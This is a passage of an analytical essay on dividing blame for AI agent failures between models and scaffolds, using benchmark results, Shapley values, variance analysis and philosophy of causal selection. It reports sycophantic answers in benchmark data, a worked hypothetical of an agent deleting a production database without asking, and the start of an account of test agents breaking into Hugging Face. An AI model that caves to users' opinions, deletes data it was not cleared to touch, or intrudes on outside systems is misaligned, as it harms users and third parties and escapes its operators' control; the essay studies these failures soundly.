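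These scaffolds were much simpler than Codex CLI or OpenCode. ReAct called the model again only if the model had used a tool, which happened in 3,517 of the 14,441 answers with the relevant data. In the other three quarters or so, the loop was a single call with longer instructions. The small average effect is therefore unsurprising, and it doesn't show that scaffolds are harmless in agents that take hundreds of steps.

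The averages also hide effects that cancel out. On the sycophancy questions, the user describes themselves, often with their political opinions, and then asks the model for its view. The percentages of answers that resisted the pressure to agree were:

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0 | 32.2 | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6 | 30.4 | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2 | 33.4 | +1.2 |
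| GPT-5.2 | 42.5 | 45.8 | +3.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0 | 29.8 | +18.8 |
| All five | 33.8 | 34.2 | +0.4 |

The average change of 0.4 points is not typical of either Opus or Llama. Opus had the best score of the five when asked directly but only the third best with map-reduce. Effects can also cancel out within a single model. The multi-agent scaffold raised DeepSeek's score on truthfulness by 9.7 points and lowered its score on bias by 9.6, so its overall score rose by only 0.6.

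Gringras explored one possible reason for the opposite movements. In map-reduce, the model writes its own sub-questions, which may or may not repeat the user's opinions. Opus's sub-questions included the user's politics, values or stated opinions in 50.4% of cases, and Llama's in only 25.8%. Llama resisted the user 35.8% of the time when its sub-questions left these details out and 12.4% when they included them. For Opus, the figures were 46.0% and 18.7%.

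If this explanation is right, the scaffold gives each model a chance to remove the pressure, and the result depends on how the model uses that chance. However, the comparison was made after the fact and between different questions, some of which may make a model more likely both to mention the user's opinions and to give in to them.

### What "0.5% of variance" means

The 0.5% figure is small partly because its denominator is the variance of individual answers. Each answer is either safe or unsafe, so that variance is p(1 − p), where p is the proportion of safe answers. Averaged over the four ways of answering, p is about 0.737, which gives a variance of 0.737 × 0.263, or about 0.194. The four safe-answer rates (75.9%, 75.1%, 75.0% and 68.6%) have a variance of about 0.0009. Dividing 0.0009 by 0.194 gives a little under 0.5%, roughly the share that Gringras reports.

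Almost all the variance comes from differences between individual answers, for example because some questions are harder. A scaffold can therefore cause many unsafe answers and still explain very little of the variance. Suppose three scaffolds each give 76% safe answers and a fourth gives 56%. The fourth produces one more unsafe answer in every five than the others do, but the choice of scaffold explains less than 4% of the variance. The scaffold's share reflects only its average effect across models, so it leaves out effects that move different models in opposite directions.

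Zhang and colleagues also report that on LOCA-Bench, the scaffold accounts for 67.2% of the variation, the model for 9.4% and their interaction for 23.4%. This is the variation between the average scores of 16 configurations, which leaves out differences between individual runs. If we instead apply the calculation above to single runs, the scaffold's share falls to about 12%, although the scores are the same. Comparing 67% with 0.5% therefore exaggerates the difference between the two experiments.

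### The missing answer options

The 7.3-point loss from map-reduce is partly due to how the scaffold handled the questions. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice. When the scaffold split a question, the model usually had to answer the sub-questions without seeing the options, which reappeared only in the last step. Gringras inspected 150 map-reduce runs and found signs of answer options in 75 of the original questions, but in only 8 of the 423 sub-question prompts.

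To test whether this mattered, Gringras put the options back into every sub-question prompt, with a note to consider them, and reran 200 questions about bias and truthfulness. The numbers of safe answers were:

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
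| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

Much of the 7.3 points therefore probably came from a design choice in one scaffold, which another version of map-reduce could avoid, so it would be a mistake to read the whole figure as a loss of safety in the models. The table doesn't show exactly how much came from that choice, because the note to consider the options may also have helped.

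Removing the options doesn't always lower the score. In a separate experiment, Gringras asked whole questions without options and used another model to grade the answers. Scores on the bias benchmark rose from 94.3% to 99.2%, although part of the rise could come from the change in grading. The harm in map-reduce may come from the last step, where the model has to turn answers to open questions into a choice among the listed options.

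The missing options resemble the rule that compaction dropped in the deleted-database example. In both cases the scaffold left out information, and the damage depended on how the model responded without it. The scaffold left out the options for all five models, but Opus lost 32 safe answers and recovered nearly all of them, while Llama lost 15 and recovered none.

### Coding agents and longer prompts

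Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, tested each of seven models in three scaffolds on command-line tasks. The models were leading systems of 2025, so the scores are out of date, but the comparison between scaffolds is still informative. Pass rates ranged from 19% for Gemini 2.5 Pro in MiniSWE, a minimal scaffold, to 45% for GPT-5 in OpenHands. In the third scaffold, Terminus2, Gemini passed 40% of the tasks, level with GPT-5. A different model came first in each scaffold. Each pairing of model and scaffold had fewer than 90 runs, so many of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

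One finding supports the view that some weaknesses belong to models in general. Human annotators, starting from drafts by Claude, classified the decisive error in each of 1,184 failed runs. In all 21 configurations, the most common were what Zhao and colleagues call epistemic errors, in which the agent had the information it needed but ignored, forgot or misread it. In one run, the message "sudo: not found" meant only that a program was missing, but the agent concluded that it lacked permission and built the folder in the wrong place. The share of epistemic errors still varied with the configuration, from 44% to 80%.

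The method may partly explain this agreement. Zhao and colleagues excluded runs that ended abnormally. These runs ended that way mainly because of infrastructure or scaffold problems, so excluding them removed many of the failures in which the scaffold's role would have been most obvious. When comparing the 21 configurations, they also grouped their nine error types into three broad categories, which could hide the kind of variation between pairings that *Pairing Matters* found.

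A scaffold can affect the results even when only its instructions change. Cho (2026), in *It's Not the Capability*, gave six models 24 small file-handling tasks with three versions of the prompt. The light version was two lines long. The balanced version added a four-step procedure and a list of files the model could change, and the strict version added six stages, success criteria and instructions for checking the work. Many developers assume that more structure makes agents more reliable and that stronger models need less of it. The numbers of tasks solved don't fit either assumption:

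| Model | Light | Balanced | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23 | 14 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 21 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 23 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3.5:2B | 0 | 14 | 1 |
| LLaMA 3.2 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Gemma4:e2B | 22 | 22 | 22 |

With the balanced prompt, Gemini completed nine fewer tasks, while the smallest Qwen model completed fourteen more. All of Gemini's failures with the longer prompts were output format errors. Cho suggests that the elaborate instructions led it to explain its work when the task required only data. Each model attempted each task only once per prompt, so differences of a few tasks, including those for Qwen3.5-122B, are weak evidence.

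### Models trained with their own scaffold

The dispositions of a model trained inside a scaffold depend partly on that scaffold, although crossed experiments treat models and scaffolds as parts that engineers can combine freely. A developer can do this training with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and the behaviour that led to success becomes more likely. Zhang and colleagues cite recent projects that train models this way in one scaffold or in several, and Co-Harness also trains its model on runs from its own scaffold.

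If such a model does worse after moving to another scaffold, the new scaffold may be worse, or the model may not be used to it. Its scores in the two scaffolds don't show which. Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5 in Codex CLI, the scaffold made by its developer, OpenAI. It solved 66% of SWE-bench-45 runs, more than any of the 16 crossed configurations. They didn't test it in any other scaffold, so the experiment doesn't show how well it would do elsewhere. Running in its own developer's scaffold doesn't guarantee a model the best result, either. On LOCA-Bench, MiniMax scored 87% in Codex CLI and GPT-5.5 scored 76%.

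Joint training also makes it harder to separate the causes of a single failure. Suppose the developer in the deleted-database example had trained the model in a scaffold that always asked the user to confirm a deletion. The model would have gained little by asking as well, and might have learned to go ahead when unsure. That habit becomes dangerous in a scaffold without a confirmation step. The equation D = M ∧ C ∧ P ∧ A still describes the run correctly, but M now depends partly on the scaffold used in training.

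"What if the scaffold had been different?" can refer to the scaffold in use or the scaffold in training. If the scaffold in use had included a confirmation step just before the deletion, the database would have survived. If the training scaffold had never asked for confirmation, the model might have learned to ask for it itself, and the database might have survived that way. So a confirmation step could have contributed to the loss by being present during training and absent during use.

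Zhang and colleagues recommend training models on the same tasks in several scaffolds, then testing them in scaffolds they have never used. This would help show which habits a model keeps in a new scaffold and which depend on a familiar one. They base this proposal on the ranking reversals and have not yet tried it.

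## Can the blame be divided into shares?

People who accept that a model and a scaffold both contributed to a failure often still assign each a share of the blame, as in "mostly the model" or "60% scaffold". If such shares were meaningful, they would show which of the two was more to blame. There are at least three ways to calculate them, and each measures something different.

### How close each condition came to being decisive

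Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, compare two elections with eleven voters. If the winner gets all eleven votes, each vote is a cause of the victory under the Halpern-Pearl definition, but each voter seems less responsible than in a 6–5 win. They therefore define a cause's degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that cause. Anything that isn't a cause scores 0. In the 6–5 election, every winning vote is already decisive, so k is 0 and the score is 1. In the 11–0 election, five other voters must change sides before the outcome depends on a given vote, so each vote scores 1/6.

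In the deleted-database example, M, C, P and A all pass the but-for test, so each scores 1. In the variant, M, P and A still score 1. C1, the lost reference to the notes file, scores 1/2 because it becomes decisive only after one other change, restoring the file's contents. C2 also scores 1/2, for the corresponding reason.

These scores are not shares, which would add up to 1. The four scores in the original example add up to 4, and the eleven voters' scores add up to 11/6. A score of 1 for the model means that changing the model alone would have prevented the deletion, which can be true even when three parts of the scaffold also score 1. Chockler and Halpern suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. They also point out that the only voter in a 1–0 election scores 1, and so does each winning voter in a 100–99 election, although those 100 voters might reasonably feel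 that they share the responsibility.

Chockler and Halpern propose the score as a measure of fault tolerance, because a system can lose any one component and still work if no single component has a high degree of responsibility for its success. The score is awkward for failures, because each team's bug looks less serious when the system contains more bugs. A third independent fault that also hid the rule, for example, would reduce the scores of C1 and C2 to 1/3. Chockler and Halpern note that American tort law often works differently. Under one of its standard principles, a defendant's responsibility does not shrink because somebody else also caused the injury.

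The score also depends on the causal model. The two engineers in the earlier lost-rule example used different intermediate variables and reached opposite conclusions about the cause. C1 scores 1 and C2 scores 0 under the first engineer's equations, and her colleague's equations reverse the scores. Chockler and Halpern discuss a restriction that excludes unreasonable situations, such as an accurate throw that misses. The restriction would lower the 1 to 1/2 in both engineers' accounts, but the other fault would still score 0, so the engineers would still disagree.

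### What somebody believed beforehand

Degree of responsibility is calculated as if the facts were known. Chockler and Halpern define a separate *degree of blame*, which depends on what a person believed before acting. For each situation the person considered possible, an investigator multiplies the action's degree of responsibility in that situation by the probability the person gave it, then adds the results. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one rifle has live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has blame 1/10.

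The same calculation applies to the engineer who issued the token in the database example. Suppose she thought there was a 1% chance that M, C and A would all hold in some later session. Her decision would have responsibility 1 in that case and 0 otherwise, so her degree of blame is 0.01. But the scaffold's release notes may have included a warning that it had no confirmation step, and an engineer who had read them might have put the chance at 20%. Relative to what she should have believed, her blame is 0.2. Chockler and Halpern illustrate this distinction with a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing its documented side effects. They add that under some legal theories, blame depends instead on what a person believes after the event. By then the engineer knows that all three conditions held, so her blame is 1.

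Investigators can use this calculation to compare engineers or companies, but it is poorly suited to comparing a model with a scaffold. They can ask an engineer what she thought likely, or argue about what she should have known. A permission setting has no beliefs, and a language model's output is at best indirect evidence of the probabilities that the definition requires. Even for people, a high figure is not a moral verdict, because the definition deliberately leaves out their intentions and the alternatives they had. The later paper *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) still describes blame as an expected degree of responsibility, so it does not make blame a share either.

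### Shares that add up to one

A method from game theory, the Shapley value, does produce shares. It divides what a group achieves among its members, and Chockler and Halpern mention it as a possible way to separate the 1–0 election from the 100–99 one. To apply it to a failure, treat the conditions as the members. The share of condition i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

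Here n is the number of conditions and v(S) is the outcome when only the conditions in the set S hold. The sum runs over every set S that does not contain condition i. Equivalently, if the conditions are added one at a time, the Shapley value of condition i is the change in the outcome when it is added, averaged over every possible order.

The original deletion happens only if all four conditions hold, so whichever condition is added last gets all the credit. Each condition comes last in 6 of the 24 possible orders, so M, C, P and A each get a share of 6/24, or 1/4.

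The variant has five conditions, which can be added in 120 orders. C1 makes the difference only if M, P and A come before it and C2 comes after it. This happens in 6 of the 120 orders, because M, P and A can be arranged in 6 ways, so C1's share is 0.05. C2's share is also 0.05. M, P and A have identical roles in the equation, so each gets a third of the remaining 0.90, or 0.30.

| | Responsibility, original | Shapley share, original | Responsibility, variant | Shapley share, variant |
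|---|---|---|---|---|
| M, P and A | 1 each | 0.25 each | 1 each | 0.30 each |
| C | 1 | 0.25 | – | – |
| C1 and C2 | – | – | 1/2 each | 0.05 each |
| Total | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

The shares in the variant are hard to accept as a measure of blame. The model lacked the rule in both cases and behaved in exactly the same way, yet its share rose to 0.30. The combined share of the faults that hid the rule fell from 0.25 to 0.10 because there were two of them instead of one. An investigator who described the same run but recorded "the rule was lost" as a single condition would give that condition 0.25. The low figures for C1 and C2 are reasonable for a team with time to fix only one bug, since repairing either fault alone would have achieved nothing.

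How finely an investigator lists the parts matters even more for the model's share. All of the following lists describe the original deletion correctly, if we assume that each added condition was also necessary:

| How the investigator lists the causes | Model's share |
|---|---|
| The model; the scaffold | 1/2 |
| M; C; P; A | 1/4 |
| M; C; P; A; no delay before deletion; no second reviewer | 1/6 |
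| The model went ahead when unsure; the model did not check what the database contained; the scaffold | 2/3 |

A model developer could therefore reduce the model's share of the blame by naming more missing safeguards, and a scaffold developer could increase that share by describing the model's behaviour in more detail, both without saying anything false.

An investigator could prevent this by first dividing the blame equally between model and scaffold, then dividing the scaffold's half among its parts. M would get 1/2 and C, P and A would get 1/6 each, and further missing safeguards would not change the model's share. But the result would then depend on how the investigator grouped the conditions. The PocketOS case, for example, involved Anthropic, Cursor, Railway and their customer. If all four contributions were necessary, an investigator who grouped conditions by owner would give the model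 1/4.

### Shapley values measured on real agents

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the MVP?*, calculated Shapley values for an agent with separate modules for planning, reasoning, action and reflection. The small model Llama3-8B ran all four by default. The researchers substituted a different model in every combination of modules, 16 in all, and divided the change in the success rate among the substitutions.

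With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of 2024, success on operating-system tasks rose from 1% to 61%. The reasoning module accounted for 46 percentage points of this gain, planning for 8, action for 7 and reflection for −1. On theorem proving, the gain was 80 points, and the action module accounted for 66 of them. The most important module changed with the task, even though the same two models were used for both.

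The size of the values also depended on the model being replaced, and changed when Yang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo as the default on the robot tasks. The ranking of the test models was more stable. For reasoning, 92% of pairs kept their order, but for reflection only 58% did, compared with about half expected by chance. All these values compare one model with another inside a fixed workflow, so they don't measure how much the scaffold contributed.

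Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, did the reverse, keeping the model fixed and switching five parts of the scaffold on and off in all 32 combinations. The parts were access to tools, a working memory, and instructions to plan, to reason in steps and to evaluate each step afterwards. Llama-3.1-8B then attempted 100 questions from each of two benchmarks, HotpotQA, which requires combining several facts, and GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics. Both use a score between 0 and 1, and the Shapley values were:

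| Part of the scaffold | HotpotQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | +0.177 | +0.194 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +0.028 | +0.023 |
| Reflection | +0.004 | +0.065 |
| Memory | −0.016 | +0.015 |
| Planning | −0.029 | −0.057 |

Liu credits tool use with 70% of the scaffold's value on HotpotQA, but that percentage treats negative values as positive. With their signs kept, the five values add up to 0.164, the actual gain from the full scaffold. Tool use therefore provided 108% of the gain, and the other parts together reduced it. A percentage above 100 causes no problem in a calculation, but it is hard to interpret as the share of the gain due to tools.

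A scaffold part can also help one model and hurt another. When Liu added reflection to tool use, the score of the 8-billion-parameter Llama fell from 0.284 to 0.212, while the 70-billion-parameter version's score rose from 0.369 to 0.441. The drop for the small model persisted over ten repeats, though it was smaller on average. The gain for the large one comes from a single set of runs. *SkillShapley*, a paper from August 2026, applies the method at an even finer level, assigning values to the individual steps of an agent's skill.

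Neither Yang's nor Liu's experiment divides anything between a model and a scaffold, but the scores of Zhang and colleagues make this possible. In their office tasks, Kimi scored only 12 out of 100 in Codex CLI. Suppose a company with that configuration moves to Qwen in OpenCode, which scored 64. The gain is 51.7 points, and the company can make the two changes in either order:

- If it changes the model first, Qwen adds 49.3 points, and OpenCode then adds 2.4.
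- If it changes the scaffold first, OpenCode adds 58.4 points, and Qwen then loses 6.7.

On average, the model accounts for 21.3 points and the scaffold for 30.4, a split of 41% to 59%. If the company moves to Qwen in Pi CLI instead, it gains 40.7 points, with the model accounting for 45.0 and the scaffold for −4.3. Kimi's poor result in Codex CLI is the same in both calculations, but the scaffold's share of the blame changes from 59% to a negative number.

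### Adding and multiplying

Some outcomes consist of separate contributions. Sober (2010), in *Apportioning causal responsibility* (first published in 1988), considers whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity. The question makes sense in classical physics because one law gives the gravitational force and another gives the electrical force. If gravity pulls with 3 units and electricity with 2 in the same direction, gravity supplies 60% of the total force. It would supply the same 3 units whatever the particle's charge.

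Lewontin (1974) argued in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* that when causes interact to produce a single event, nobody can give each of them a quantity. In his example, we can compare two bricklayers' contributions to a wall by counting each man's bricks. But if one man only prepares mortar for the other, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks makes no sense. Lewontin, a geneticist, was criticizing attempts to measure how much of a human trait comes from genes and how much from the environment.

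Multiplication is the simplest case of this. A field 3 metres long and 2 metres wide has an area of 6 square metres, and no part of that area belongs to the length alone. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, but each dimension's share of the sum depends on the unit of measurement, so the shares don't describe the field itself. Length's share is 61% in metres (log 3 out of log 6) and 52% in centimetres (log 300 out of log 60,000).

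The deletion equation is also a product, because "and" works like multiplication when every condition is either 0 or 1. Failure rates can multiply too. Suppose an agent loses data whenever its model proposes a harmful command and its scaffold lets the command through. Model X proposes one in 10% of runs and model Y in 2%. Scaffold A lets half of these commands through and scaffold B lets a tenth through, whichever model proposed them. The failure rates are then:

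| | Scaffold A | Scaffold B |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | 5% | 1% |
| Model Y | 1% | 0.2% |

For a company that uses model X in scaffold A, replacing the model would prevent 80% of failures. Replacing the scaffold would also prevent 80%, and replacing both would prevent 96%. Both 80% figures are correct and useful, but they can't be shares of one total, because the two replacements would prevent mostly the same failures.

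Changing the model lowers the failure rate by 4 percentage points in scaffold A but only 0.8 in scaffold B, so this table has an interaction if we compare differences. It has none if we compare ratios, because the change cuts failures to a fifth in both scaffolds. An interaction in percentage points is therefore not enough to show that two components are deeply entangled. A reversal of ranking is stronger evidence, because when one model is better in the first scaffold and worse in the second, no change of scale that preserves the order of scores can remove the interaction.

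### Shares of variance

Lewontin observed that scientists usually get around the problem of interacting causes by changing the question. They ask how much of the variation in height across a population of plants is associated with genetic differences, rather than how much of one plant's height comes from its genes. The usual method, analysis of variance, splits each result into an overall average, an effect of each factor, an interaction and a remainder due to chance.

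For a crossed experiment, the factors are the model and the scaffold. DeepSeek solved 36.11% of the SWE-bench-45 runs in Codex CLI and 32.22% in OpenCode, while MiniMax solved 30.56% and 62.78%. The calculation runs as follows:

1. The average of the four scores is 40.42.
2. MiniMax averages 46.67 and DeepSeek 34.17, so the model effect is 6.25 points either way.
3. OpenCode averages 47.50 and Codex CLI 33.34, so the scaffold effect is 7.08 points either way.
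4. These effects predict 40.42 + 6.25 + 7.08 = 53.75 for MiniMax in OpenCode. The real score is 62.78, and the missing 9.03 points are the interaction.

The interaction has the same size in the other three cells, but it is positive for DeepSeek in Codex CLI and negative in the other two. Squaring the effects attributes 23% of the variance to the model, 29% to the scaffold and 48% to the interaction.

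Zhang and colleagues single out these four scores because the ranking reverses, so the interaction is unusually large. Other selections from the same experiment give very different shares:

| Benchmark | Models | Scaffolds | Model | Scaffold | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench-45 | DeepSeek, MiniMax | Codex CLI, OpenCode | 23% | 29% | 48% |
| SWE-bench-45 | DeepSeek, Qwen | All four | 73% | 23% | 4% |
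| SWE-bench-45 | MiniMax, Kimi | All four | 19% | 80% | 1% |
| SWE-bench-45 | All four | All four | 34% | 34% | 32% |
| VitaBench | All four | All four | 86% | 3% | 11% |

These figures divide the variance between average scores, and the interaction column includes some chance variation. The second and third rows use the same tasks and scaffolds. Someone who tested only DeepSeek and Qwen would conclude that the model matters about three times as much as the scaffold, while someone who tested only MiniMax and Kimi would conclude that the scaffold matters about four times as much as the model. The interaction almost disappears within each pair because the two models respond to the scaffolds in similar ways, but it reappears when all four models are included.

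Lewontin's main objection was that an analysis of variance is local, so its result depends on which genotypes and environments happen to be common in the population. A small genetic share can mean that genes hardly affect the trait, or only that the individuals in the sample have nearly the same genes. He recommended studying the *norm of reaction* instead, which is the full table of what each genotype produces in each environment. For agents, a crossed experiment already provides such a table, which contains more information than any shares calculated from it.

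Lewontin also warned against treating a source's share as the amount of variation that would disappear if that source were held constant. In the SWE-bench-45 scores, the scaffold explains 34% of the variance across all 16 configurations. Using only Codex CLI would cut the variance by about half, while using only OpenCode would raise it by 30%, because the four models differ more in OpenCode than they do on average.

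Northcott reinforced this critique more than thirty years later, arguing that analysis of variance is ill-suited to measuring the strength of causes. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, complains that Lewontin's examples blur the difference between an effect, which is a difference in outcomes, and a measurable factor. The complaint applies to agents as well. "A scaffold effect of 7.08 points" describes a difference in test scores, not a measurable feature of either scaffold.

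### When the model's share grows by itself

Many reports on agents use a simpler kind of share, the percentage of failures in each category. Readers may take a category such as "reasoning errors" to be the model's part. *Three Roles, One Model* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano et al., 2026) shows how such a percentage can change while the model stays the same.

They tested Qwen3-8B, a small model, on 168 tasks in a simulated set of everyday apps. Then they improved only the scaffold. One extra call to the same model summarised the history while preserving passwords and earlier results, and another checked each piece of code against the documentation before it ran. Successes rose from 5 tasks to 10 in the compressed version of the model that they used for this comparison. GPT-4o gave every failed run one main category:

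| Main category | Before (163 failures) | After (158 failures) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning or planning | 43 (26.4%) | 54 (34.2%) |
| Wrong arguments or format in a call | 29 (17.8%) | 15 (9.5%) |
| Login or credentials | 46 (28.2%) | 43 (27.2%) |
| Everything else | 45 (27.6%) | 46 (29.1%) |

McClendon and colleagues call this "unmasking". On their reading, the model reasons no worse than before, but runs that used to fail because of a badly formed call now continue long enough to fail because of a bad plan. If so, those runs already contained two obstacles, each enough to prevent success, and the single label recorded only one. Improving the scaffold then makes the model look responsible for more of the failures.

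The evidence for this explanation is suggestive at best. A language model assigned the labels, and a run with several problems could plausibly have received a different one. The new scaffold may also have caused some of the planning errors, for example by leaving something out of a summary. McClendon and colleagues found that the checking step sometimes made up values such as user numbers because it had no access to the earlier conversation. Another of their tables gives the same "before" counts for the uncompressed model, although 163 failures match only the compressed model's success rate.

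Whatever explains the rise from 26.4% to 34.2%, it can't be a change in the model, because the model's weights were the same throughout. The category also doesn't separate the model's failures from the scaffold's. Many of the badly formed calls happened because the model used functions without reading their documentation, even though it was explicitly told to read it, and a reader could count those calls against the model too.

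### A fixed set of configurations

Shares are more defensible when the set of models and scaffolds is fixed. A company may have approved four of each, with no plans to add others, and may want to know whether choosing the model or the scaffold carefully would help more. If its work resembles VitaBench, the 86% share for the model is a good answer. The company should compare models closely and can let each team keep its preferred scaffold. Another set of models would give a different figure, but that doesn't matter to this company as long as it repeats the calculation when its set changes.

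Interactions can also be small enough to ignore within such a set. Liu found that a formula with one fixed effect for each scaffold part, and no interactions, explained 91.6% of the variance in the small Llama's 32 average scores on HotpotQA. When Liu predicted each combination's score from the other 31, the simple formula still explained 87%, while a formula with an extra term for every pair of parts explained only 75%. Much of this success probably comes from the effect of tools, since combinations with tools averaged 0.204 and those without averaged 0.043. Still, separate effects are a good summary for someone who uses that model on those questions. Lewontin likewise allowed that the analysis of variance matches the analysis of causes in one very special case.

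Shapley values can also be defended as a practical way to split costs. Suppose a model supplier, a scaffold developer and a hosting company agree in advance to use them to divide the cost of any joint failure. The method always divides the whole cost, charges parties with interchangeable roles the same amount, and charges nothing to a party whose product made no difference in any combination. If a deletion needed all three products, each company would pay a third. They would owe those amounts because they had agreed on the list of parties, much as three business partners may split a loss equally without believing that each caused a third of it.

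## Why is one cause named after an incident?

After an incident, companies usually name one cause, such as "user error" or "a misconfiguration", and rarely publish shares of blame, even if they know that the failure needed several conditions. Philosophers call singling out one cause *causal selection*. Bebb and Beebee, in *Causal selection and egalitarianism*, contrast it with the "egalitarian" idea that everything an effect depends on is equally a cause of it. By that standard, the electricity powering a laptop caused an email to go out just as much as the person who hit "send" did, though hardly anyone would mention the electricity.

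The but-for test and its successors count M, C, P and A equally as causes of the deleted database, so something else must explain why people pick one. Franklin-Hall (2015), in *Explaining Causal Selection with Explanatory Causal Economy*, notes that most writers since the philosopher John Stuart Mill have thought only practical interests could explain the choice. She looks for a more principled answer in a trade-off between abstraction, which leaves out detail, and stability, which keeps an explanation true when circumstances change. It isn't obvious which condition this trade-off would select in the database case. A narrower token would have saved the data with almost any model and any summary, but so would a confirmation step, provided the developer read what she was confirming.

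### Abnormal conditions and voluntary acts

Hart and Honoré gave the best-known account of selection in *Causation in the Law* (1959). They argued that both lawyers and ordinary speakers look for a departure from the usual course of things. Oxygen is a mere condition of most fires, but if it leaks into a part of a factory that engineers keep free of it, people will say that the leak caused the fire. Duties and routines also help define what is usual. When flowers die for lack of water, people blame the gardener and not the neighbours, who didn't water them either. Likewise, the missing confirmation step can stand out among countless absent safeguards if scaffolds of that kind normally have one.

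Hart and Honoré also argued that people usually stop tracing causes back when they reach a voluntary human act. When someone deliberately sets fire to a house, people don't usually trace the cause back to the shop that sold the matches.

People disagree about whether a model's output resembles such an act, and this affects where they stop looking for a cause. Someone who thinks of the model as an agent may stop at "it decided to delete the database", while someone who thinks of it as a tool will look past the command to whoever set the permissions. Hart and Honoré were writing about human beings, so their theory doesn't settle this. But even if we treat the model's command as an act, there is reason to look further, because they did not regard an act as fully voluntary if the person was mistaken about important facts. In the invented case, the model no longer had the rule about production.

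The order of events matters too. When two people do the same thing one after the other, participants in experiments tend to name the second person as the cause, although this preference almost disappears if only the first broke a norm. A model's command usually comes after the engineers' decisions about permissions, which may be one reason people blame the model so readily.

Hesslow (1988), in *The Problem of Causal Selection*, offers a more general explanation. A person who asks why something happened is comparing it with cases in which it didn't, and selects as the cause a condition that differs between them. Schweder similarly argues that the questioner's beliefs and presuppositions fix a "reference class" for the explanation. Both ideas resemble Mackie's "field", and neither gives everyone a reason to choose the same comparison. People often compare what happened with what should have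 happened.

### The missing pens

In *Cause and Norm* (2009), Hitchcock and Knobe developed this idea into a theory of causal judgement. Their "norms" cover both what usually happens and what ought to happen. They claim that norms affect which counterfactuals seem relevant, which in turn affects what people call a cause. People naturally ask what would have happened if someone who broke a rule had followed it, but they are less likely to ask what would have happened if someone who behaved properly had done something else.

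An experiment by Knobe and Fraser, published in 2008, illustrates the theory. Participants read about a receptionist in a philosophy department who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. Both groups take pens anyway, despite the receptionist's repeated email reminders. One Monday morning, Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen. Later that day, the receptionist needs to write down an important message, but no pens are left.

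On average, the participants then agreed that Professor Smith had caused the problem and disagreed that the assistant had, even though the receptionist would have had a pen if either of them had left one. The professor's act was not unusual, because professors in the story typically take pens. The notable difference between the two was that only the professor broke a rule.

*Causal selection and causal decision theory* (McHugh, 2024) compares this story with a version in which the reminders say that both groups may take pens. McHugh uses the comparison to illustrate "abnormal inflation", the tendency to see something as more of a cause when it breaks a norm.

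The experiment tests how people use the word "caused", which may not tell us what causation is. Participants might have treated the question as a polite way of asking who was to blame, in which case they could accept that both people were causes and still give different answers about them. Hitchcock and Knobe think the influence of norms has a purpose. *Cause and Norm* points out that people can predict events and make rational decisions without the concept of the actual cause of an event. On their view, the concept is useful because it picks out good targets for intervention. The receptionist could protect her supply of pens by stopping either group, but it makes more sense to stop the people who had no right to take them.

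### Which norm did the agent's failure break?

In the deleted-database example, each of the four conditions would break a different norm:

| Condition | Norm that would make it "the" cause | Who would have had to follow the norm |
|---|---|---|
| M: the model goes ahead when unsure | Models ask before deleting data if they are unsure | The model's developer, through training |
| C: compaction drops the rule | Summaries keep the user's standing rules | The scaffold's developer |
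| P: the token permits deletion | Operators give agents the narrowest token that the task allows | Whoever issued the token |
| A: no confirmation step | Agents need a person's approval to delete data | The scaffold's developer or the operator |

If everyone accepted only the norm about tokens, they would probably agree that P was the cause, even though the equation D = M ∧ C ∧ P ∧ A would not change. If all four norms applied, the run would have broken all of them, so norms alone would not single out one cause.

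A dispute about the cause can therefore be a dispute about duties. Suppose a model developer blames the token, and the company that issued the token blames the model. They may agree about what would have happened with a narrower token or a more cautious model, but they disagree about whether the company should have restricted the token or could rely on the model to ask. More logs won't resolve this, but a contract or the product's documentation might. Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame raises a similar issue when it is based on what an engineer should have believed.

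People may also name different causes depending on whether they judge by common practice or good practice. If most companies give their agents broad tokens, a broad token is statistically normal, and a model that deletes without asking looks like the exception. A security engineer may still think that tokens ought to be narrow and name P as the cause. The result with the pens suggests that a clear rule can outweigh common practice, but many rules for agents are much less clear than the receptionist's emails.

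Official explanations often use terms that imply a norm was broken. "Misconfiguration" implies that somebody configured a system wrongly, "user error" that a user made a mistake, and "misalignment" that a model behaved in a way it shouldn't have. "The test machine could reach the internet" may describe the same condition as "misconfiguration" without implying that anyone failed in a duty.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

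In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI published its explanation on 26 August in a technical report and a blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It consulted outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, but wrote both documents itself.

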